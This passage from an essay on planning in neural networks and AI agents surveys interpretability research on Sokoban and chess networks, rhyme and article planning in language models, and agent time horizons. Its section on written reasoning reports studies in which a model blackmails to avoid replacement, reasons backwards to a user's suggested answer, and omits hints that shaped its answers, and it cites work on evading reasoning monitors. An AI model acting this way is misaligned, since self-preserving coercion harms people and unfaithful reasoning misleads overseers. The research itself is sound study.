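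The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists largely of examples. In one level, the probes first read a plan to push a box down a short corridor to a nearby target. That plan would fail because the player would block the corridor and couldn't get round to the far side of the box. A few ticks later, the plan has changed to a longer route that works. In other examples, the plan changes after a wall appears or disappears partway through a level. The network builds several paths at a time, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Programmers call this bidirectional search, which is efficient when both the start and the goal are known.

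There is also some statistical evidence. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, the network had 15 extra ticks, during which its decoded plan became a better predictor of its later behaviour. This could mean only that the network was gradually settling on a plan, not improving it. But extra time also helps the network solve more levels, and this benefit appeared during training at about the stage when the probes began to work well.

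### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes another network of the same design and identifies much of the mechanism. Some of the network's activation grids each represent pushes in one direction. A high activation on a square of a "right" grid means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The connections within the grid then raise the activation of the next square to the right, where the box would end up. So the network had learned part of a world model, namely how each push changes a box's position, although it was not explicitly trained to learn one.

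Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same connections carry these back along a path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. If two directions compete at one square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. This mechanism fills much of the gap in the evidence on evaluation, because it shows how a path blocked by a wall loses its influence before the player moves.

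The network evaluates routes oddly, however, because its activations don't encode their length. Each step slightly reduces the reward, so a textbook planner would add up the penalties along each route and take the route with the smaller total. In the network, paths grow by a few squares per tick, so a shorter path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. This process falls between Hobbes's account of deliberation and Dewey's. As in Hobbes's account, the stronger tendency wins, but each tendency belongs to a path that represents pushes the player hasn't made yet.

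Knowing the mechanism also exposed a weakness in the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the network's next move to one they had chosen in 86.3% of cases by writing directly to the box grids, and in 82.5% by using a probe's pattern. For the grids that hold the player's path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes had mixed the real plan with activations that only correlate with it.

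In another experiment, they wiped what the network had carried over from earlier moves in the 59 grids that hold paths, so that it had to recompute their contents. The proportion of levels it solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped 37 other grids. A Sokoban board always shows everything relevant to the next move, so the network doesn't need information about earlier boards. It seems to carry over mainly its plan, including moves for a later stage. For instance, some grids store the direction in which a second box will cross a square while a first box has yet to cross that square in a different direction.

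Because of this memory, the DRC network isn't strictly a present-input agent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a kind of network that ordinarily keeps nothing from one input to the next. But they leave open whether networks with a general design would learn to plan in environments less grid-like than Sokoban.

### Chess from a single position

Chess networks are a better test of what an agent can do with present input alone, because some receive one position and choose a move in one pass. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a player. They took ten million games between people and had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches many moves ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, producing about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a network to predict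 the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores each legal move and chooses the highest-scoring one.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level on the site where it played. Its rating against other programs was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. It can't have memorised its answers, since games soon reach positions nobody has played before. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

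This is a sophisticated case of what Kirsh called being "pre-tuned to the future". Stockfish did the looking ahead, for the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor, and training compressed the results into the network's connections. The network's scores are a little like cached values, except that it can produce them for positions that weren't in its training data. We can't tell from the network's strength how it does this. It might look ahead internally, or it might recognise features that usually go with a good score.

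Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a different network, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for signs of looking ahead. Leela normally combines its network with a search program. The researchers removed the search program and adjusted the network to take only the current board as input. This network had also learned from a planner, because its training data came from searches by an earlier version of Leela.

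In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until White's next turn.

To test this, they made a slightly altered board for each puzzle, such as one with a piece removed, on which Leela no longer rated the winning move highly. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board. When they did this in one of the later layers for the square of the third move, counting both players' moves (h4 in the example), the average effect was enough to reduce a 50% probability of choosing the right first move to 13%. For the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle, the average effect would have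 reduced it only to about 37%.

They also traced how information passes between squares through components of the network called attention heads. In one head, a single number often controls how much information passes from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this number to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%, or more, in over a tenth of the puzzles, even though it is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information about a rook that would land on h4, the network could no longer use information about what the rook would do there. Blocking the relevant heads had an effect at least as large in 60% of the longer puzzles.

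A probe given the square of the first move could predict the square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random connections.

The 92% applies to a select group of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. This was a sensible way to test whether Leela ever looks ahead, but it doesn't show how often Leela does so in ordinary games. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. Because the researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle, they had evidence that Leela looks ahead, but not yet that it compares possible futures.

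### Two lines, seven moves and a forgotten checkmate

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs that Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles where it was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Replacing the activations for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network weighed the two lines against each other, a step that James's candle scheme lacked.

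Cruz also found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, again counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. The probe was much less accurate for the seventh move than for the third, though still better than a probe of a random network. How the network processed later moves depended heavily on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed, and it mattered more if the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head made much difference.

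Probes could find information about the opponent's moves, but replacing the activations for a square that only the opponent would move to had little effect on Leela's choice. The opponent's reply may have been obvious in most of these positions, as Jenner and colleagues suggest, or the network may use the information less directly.

Leela's network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

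The look-ahead itself seemed to work in these positions. The third move's square was again unusually important, the same head passed information back from it, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually ended up with a quiet, safe move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected the cause was a preference for safe play, learned from ordinary games, where such play is usually right. They tested this by shifting the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

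Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training data, and it strongly favoured the correct move. The training procedure was therefore not at fault, at least in any simple way. Another part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one in 97% of cases. So a network can represent a good outcome, have the means to rate it correctly, and still choose wrongly because of a general tendency towards cautious moves. For James's argument, this means that representing consequences is not enough for good deliberation, because they must also outweigh whatever else influences the choice.

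### Could it all be heuristics?

Cruz admits that he can't determine whether Leela plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned a pattern such as "if a sacrifice would draw the pawn away and a rook could reach the open file, sacrifice". The square h4 would be part of that pattern because of where the pieces stand now. Disturbing the activations for h4 would then change Leela's choice even if nothing in the network represented a future rook there. The dependence on types of position and the special mechanisms for checkmate both fit this explanation. It also has a precedent in a 2025 study by Nikankin and others, which, according to Sandmann and colleagues, found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure.

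But some of the details are hard to explain as pattern matching. The rook heads matter because of what a rook could do from a square it has not reached yet, so a pattern would have to include those effects too. Cruz also found that the same head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. This suggests that the network can reuse a step at different depths, which is closer to looking ahead than having a separate pattern for each depth.

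The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, where researchers can describe how the network extends and abandons paths. They also found that it formed workable plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including some with extra boxes and some with no player. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that extend paths, which enabled their network to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Rules fitted to common positions would probably not have worked on a board that much larger.

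Yet each of those connections alone is a very simple rule: if a box will be pushed right from here, mark the next square. This network plans by applying many such rules in sequence. The two readings are therefore more compatible than they seem. A network built from heuristics can still plan if its intermediate results represent later situations and its choice changes when those results change. The Sokoban network meets this test, and Leela probably does in some sharp tactical positions.

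### Foresight without a memory of the game

The version of Leela in these experiments receives only present input, so James's phrase "present sensational stimuli alone" describes its input accurately. But more than the present affects its choice, because its activations seem to include information about moves that nobody has made. The interventions are evidence that a network uses its predictions, whereas the theorem about agents with many goals implied only that a capable agent encodes a model. Leela still needs a store of some kind, since its knowledge of what follows from a move is in its trained connections.

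The searchless player's games show the effects of forgetting. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and a single board doesn't show how often it has occurred. This is the same problem as in the T-maze. The player also had trouble finishing games it was winning easily. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so it might start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next move, and it sometimes failed to win as a result. Ruoss and colleagues had another program check for repetitions, and they let Stockfish choose among the best moves when all of them were winning. The rating of 2895 includes this help.

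Unlike Schlosser's holidaymaker, the searchless player cannot keep to a decision. But it also wavered because its scores did not favor earlier wins. Suppose the training data had discounted later wins, so that checkmate in three moves scored higher than checkmate in five. If the scores were accurate, a player with no memory would then choose a move that brought checkmate closer each turn, and it would finish the game.

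## Language models and the agents built on them

Like the searchless chess player, a language model chooses one step at a time, but its input includes what it has already produced. It is a neural network that receives a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the result.

At each step, the model's output depends on its parameters and the text so far. Training sets the parameters, which normally stay fixed while the model runs. The text contains the model's instructions, any input from users or other programs, and the model's own earlier output. The network can also use the activations it computed at earlier tokens, but these aren't an independent memory, since the same parameters and text would produce them again.

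This makes "present inputs alone" ambiguous. Every language model acts on present input alone if that input is the whole text, but if it is only the newest token, the model also has an almost perfect record of its past. The text can also include predictions of harm, which James thought a creature without a loop-line must lack. Suppose a model that is tidying someone's files has written that deleting a folder would also delete the backup. At the next step, that prediction is part of the model's input, just as the heat and the damp ground are part of the input to James's walker.

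A model's written predictions are easy to find, but it might also make predictions in its activations without writing them down. Researchers have looked for this latent planning mostly in poetry and grammar, where an early word sometimes has to fit a later one.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether it had planned the rhyme or looked for one only when it reached the last word, the researchers broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

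When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before the rhyme to fit. In the original line, the same features had promoted words that introduce a comparison, which helps explain the "like a" before "rabbit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A line about moonlight that had ended with "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

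As in the Sokoban experiment, the intervention made the model behave as the new plan implied. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, as if the model had two options open, but this doesn't show that it imagined a line for each and compared them. The future event was one of the model's own words, so the experiment is better evidence that the model works towards a goal than that it predicts how its actions will affect the world.

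### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think that earlier researchers used the word "planning" too freely. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could easily predict its later output from its activations. They therefore require an inner representation of a future word or concept to do two things:

1. It causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning).
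2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The second condition is harder to meet. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin did not influence the word leading up to "Austin".

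Hanna and Ameisen wrote short prompts in which the correct next word depends on the word after it. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Other prompts required a choice between "is" and "are" before a number, or between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before a noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

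Every model got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a", which is much more common in English. Some of the smaller models could work out the answer to a sum and still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could find the coming word but had trouble using it to choose the verb.

The researchers then switched off the features for the planned word, which made the models worse at producing "an" but hardly affected "a". When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying these features by five made it much more likely to do so, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Writing "a" therefore seems to work like a habit that doesn't depend on the planned noun, and the noun matters when the model needs to write "an" instead.

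The "accountant" feature promotes "an" largely through other features that select the article. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted it while freezing all the others, its effect became much weaker. This is evidence against the objection that the feature simply favours the word "an", with no planning involved. Even so, the model is preparing for something only one word away.

The models met only the first condition on rhyming couplets, where the planned word is several words away. The largest model found a true rhyme for about 60% of first lines. When the researchers replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did.

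The models seem to write most of the line with little influence from how it will end. Near the end, other features make them attend to the first line and retrieve the sound they need. They can do this because the first line is still available to them, whereas the agent in the T-maze has to remember a sign it can no longer see when it reaches the junction.

### Present at the line break but not in use

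*Where's the Plan?* examines the line break in more models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of models and found that the larger ones had information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations at one point in a couplet with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme. These are the results when they replaced the activations in every layer:

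| Model (billions of parameters) | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32) | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 (70) | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 85% | 67% |

Only the larger Gemma model relied on the information at the line break. The other models also had this information there, but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In the larger Gemma model, five attention heads carried most of the information from that word to the line break. The result comes from five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large to be due to the small sample.

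This is another case of a system that encodes something without using it. Even for Gemma, Ma and Rui showed that the line break influences the rhyme but did not show that the words in between prepare for it, so they have evidence for only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. It ended its line with "habit", but the features for that word had an effect only just before the model wrote it. So a model that plans and one that improvises can produce equally good couplets, and a reader couldn't tell from the poems which model had planned.

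The same small model did seem to plan in some simple programming tasks. Of 60 tasks that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the "1" that would later pick out that element was already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

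The researchers' test requires that suppressing a feature change the next token, change something later, and remove the planned token from the output. This is a weaker test than injecting a new goal and seeing whether the model works towards it. Any disturbance that makes the model write a different program may also remove a token that belonged to the original one. The researchers excluded cases where the output became nonsense, but a disturbance can also remove the "1" as a side effect while leaving a sensible program.

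A more suggestive case comes from a version of the model without the extra training that teaches it to follow instructions. When it had to write a formula, it had features for both a right and a wrong continuation, and it wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the wrong continuation made it write the right one. The two plans were competing, but the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted what each formula would lead to.

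None of these studies examined a model nearly as capable as the strongest ones of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models were better at both kinds of planning, so models larger than those studied may well plan further ahead. How much further is unknown, because the method requires training an additional set of networks for each model, and few researchers have done this for large ones.

### False first steps

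Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that language models often start writing before they have settled on a plan. They propose that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model is uncertain about what should follow. It therefore begins with whatever is generally likely, and its plan becomes more definite as its own output accumulates in the text.

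In one experiment, two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, each wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of British adults. The researchers tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations at earlier points. The predictions were good for the next few numbers but soon became poor further ahead. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, and for one model they became almost perfect.

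That improvement could come from repetition. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, which sometimes makes a model repeat itself, and repetitive lists would be easy to predict for the same reason as 0, 2, 4, 6. The experiment also didn't alter any activations, so it can't show that the information they held about later numbers influenced what the model wrote.

In the other experiment, which had a right answer, the models were given 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama-3.1-8B's first number averaged about −2, and its later numbers corrected the error. When the researchers started again with the model's own numbers as the examples, its first number averaged about 9, so familiar text seemed to correct the initial error.

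But this pattern was not consistent. For Llama, the bias shrank clearly at three of the seven averages tested, but at 30 and −30 the first number moved further from the truth. For the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the differences was statistically significant. The results suggest that a model's first steps can be a poor guide to where it will end up, but they only weakly support the familiarity explanation.

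### Reasoning on the page

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps a lot if a system plans only a few words ahead in its activations, because it can write down several options, predict what each would lead to, and read the predictions back when it chooses. A model that does this properly is carrying out Dewey's rehearsal in text instead of in imagination.

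The consequences a model writes down may not affect its choice. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. But its activations showed that one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

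That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have caused the answer. But reasoning written before an answer can also be derived from it. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model had to multiply a cosine that it couldn't calculate by five, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get this number. This is competent backward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but the model was planning to reach the user's answer, and the written steps only appear to support that answer.

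In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. So when a model lists consequences in its reasoning, the list may omit the consideration that determined its answer.

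Even when a model omits a reason that influenced its choice, the reasons it does write down may have contributed too. Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues tested the effect of written reasons more directly in *Thought Branches* (2025). One of their scenarios puts a model in charge of a company's email, where it learns that it is about to be replaced and finds material it could use for blackmail. Models that choose blackmail often write about their own survival first. The researchers went back to such sentences, had the model write them again many times, and compared what followed when the content differed. The sentences about survival had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

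The stated consequence here mostly accompanies the choice rather than causing it. But the same researchers found that some sentences matter a great deal. When they removed an important statement of a plan, the model tended to restate it in other words, and keeping it out altogether had a large effect. Sentences inserted by hand had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had written itself, so experiments that rely on edited text may underestimate the effect of the reasoning.

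Task difficulty probably explains part of this variation. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can act on a simple hint, such as a professor's remark, without writing anything. If using the hint takes a long calculation, the model usually has to write down the steps, which show what it is doing. Written consequences are therefore most likely to guide a choice when the model couldn't have worked them out in its activations.

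### Where the agent's store ends

An agent built on a language model is a program that runs the model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model selects. The program often lets the model search the web, run other programs, and keep notes in files that the model can open days later. If those notes include predictions of what will happen after each action, it is unclear whether the stored predictions are part of the agent or only something it has access to.

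Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference. They start with a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They claim that each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, one could draw the boundary around a whole neural network, or around only its last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment.

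If we count only a language model's parameters as the agent, its notes are part of its surroundings, like the signs that lead Facchin's Benedetta to the cathedral, and its only record of its past is what it is currently reading. If we count the notes as part of the agent too, it has a long memory that grows every day. This choice also affects whether the agent counts as adapting. Its parameters stay the same whatever happens, but it can read that a road has closed and choose another one.

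This argument shows that the question "does the agent have a store?" is incomplete unless we specify the agent's boundary, but it doesn't make every answer arbitrary. Wherever we draw the boundary, we can change a prediction in the notes and see whether the action changes. We can also find out where the prediction came from. If the model wrote it, the parameters held the knowledge that produced it. If the agent queried a chess engine for the best move, the engine looked ahead and the model only used its output. An agent defined to include the engine is therefore a planning system, though it may not be one if the engine is excluded.

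Abel and colleagues present their case as philosophical and leave open how to choose between frames. One possible guide is *The Extended Mind* (1998), an essay by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that they cite. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts its contents. By this standard, a file that an agent reads before every action is a good candidate for part of its store, but a web page it happens to find is not.

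For James's question, the wider boundary, which includes the agent's notes, is usually more informative, because the agent's response to news about an outcome may depend on what is in them. But a system can ignore a prediction in its notes, just as it can represent a rhyme at the line break and not use that representation to produce the rhyme it writes. Including the notes places the prediction inside the agent but doesn't show that the agent uses it.

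### What long tasks show

The most widely quoted evidence that these agents can plan is the length of the tasks they complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes.

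By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure reliably. In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

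The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how far ahead the model plans. A person who spends two working days on a program normally has to plan, but a model may complete the same program without planning. The agent in the corridor can walk through ten thousand cells with the rule "always go right", and a programming agent may similarly get through a long task by responding to one error message after another. Most mistakes in software are also reversible, which was Kirsh's condition for acting successfully on present cues alone.

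A longer horizon could even come from fewer slips, with no more foresight than before. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Suppose a task consists of five-minute steps and any failed step ruins it. A 50-minute task has 10 steps and a 16-hour task has 192, so to succeed half the time, an agent needs these success rates per step:

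50 minutes: 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 93.3%

16 hours: 0.5^(1/192) ≈ 99.6%

An agent that improved from the lower rate to the higher one would have a horizon 19 times as long, even if it never looked beyond the current step. Real agents often recover from their mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

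Tasks that call for judgment are more revealing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent can't tell whether a design is good by running it and reading an error message, so it has to foresee what the evaluation would reveal. Poor foresight might explain the failure, but so might poor taste or a lack of training on such work.

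METR itself reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole by people rather than by automatic tests. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both points concern how much agents can do, and even horizons that were accurate for everyday work would not show how agents do it.

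Success on many different tasks is somewhat better evidence of an encoded model than success on long tasks, because the theorem about agents with many goals implies that sufficiently broad competence requires such a model. An experimenter could adapt outcome devaluation to test whether an agent uses its model. Suppose an agent is preparing a brochure and has not yet laid out the version for a client's printer. It then reads, in a message about something else, that the client has sold the printer. If it drops the layout without being told to, it has connected that step with an outcome that no longer matters. The situation would need to be unlike those in the agent's training, because otherwise the agent might only be repeating a familiar response to such news.

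How these agents choose may also matter ethically. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues propose that an AI system might have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake, if it is conscious or if it is a robust agent. By robust agency they mean, roughly, pursuing goals through states and processes such as beliefs, desires, planning and reasoning. They claim only a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon meet such a standard and that meeting it would be enough for moral status. The experiments that change a planned word or a written reason provide the most direct evidence of robust agency, because they test whether planning or reasoning guides the output. Long task horizons are much weaker evidence, since an agent might achieve them with reliable reactions. Abel and colleagues' argument also raises the question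 of whether moral status would belong to the model alone or to the model together with its notes. None of this evidence can show whether agency without feeling would matter morally.
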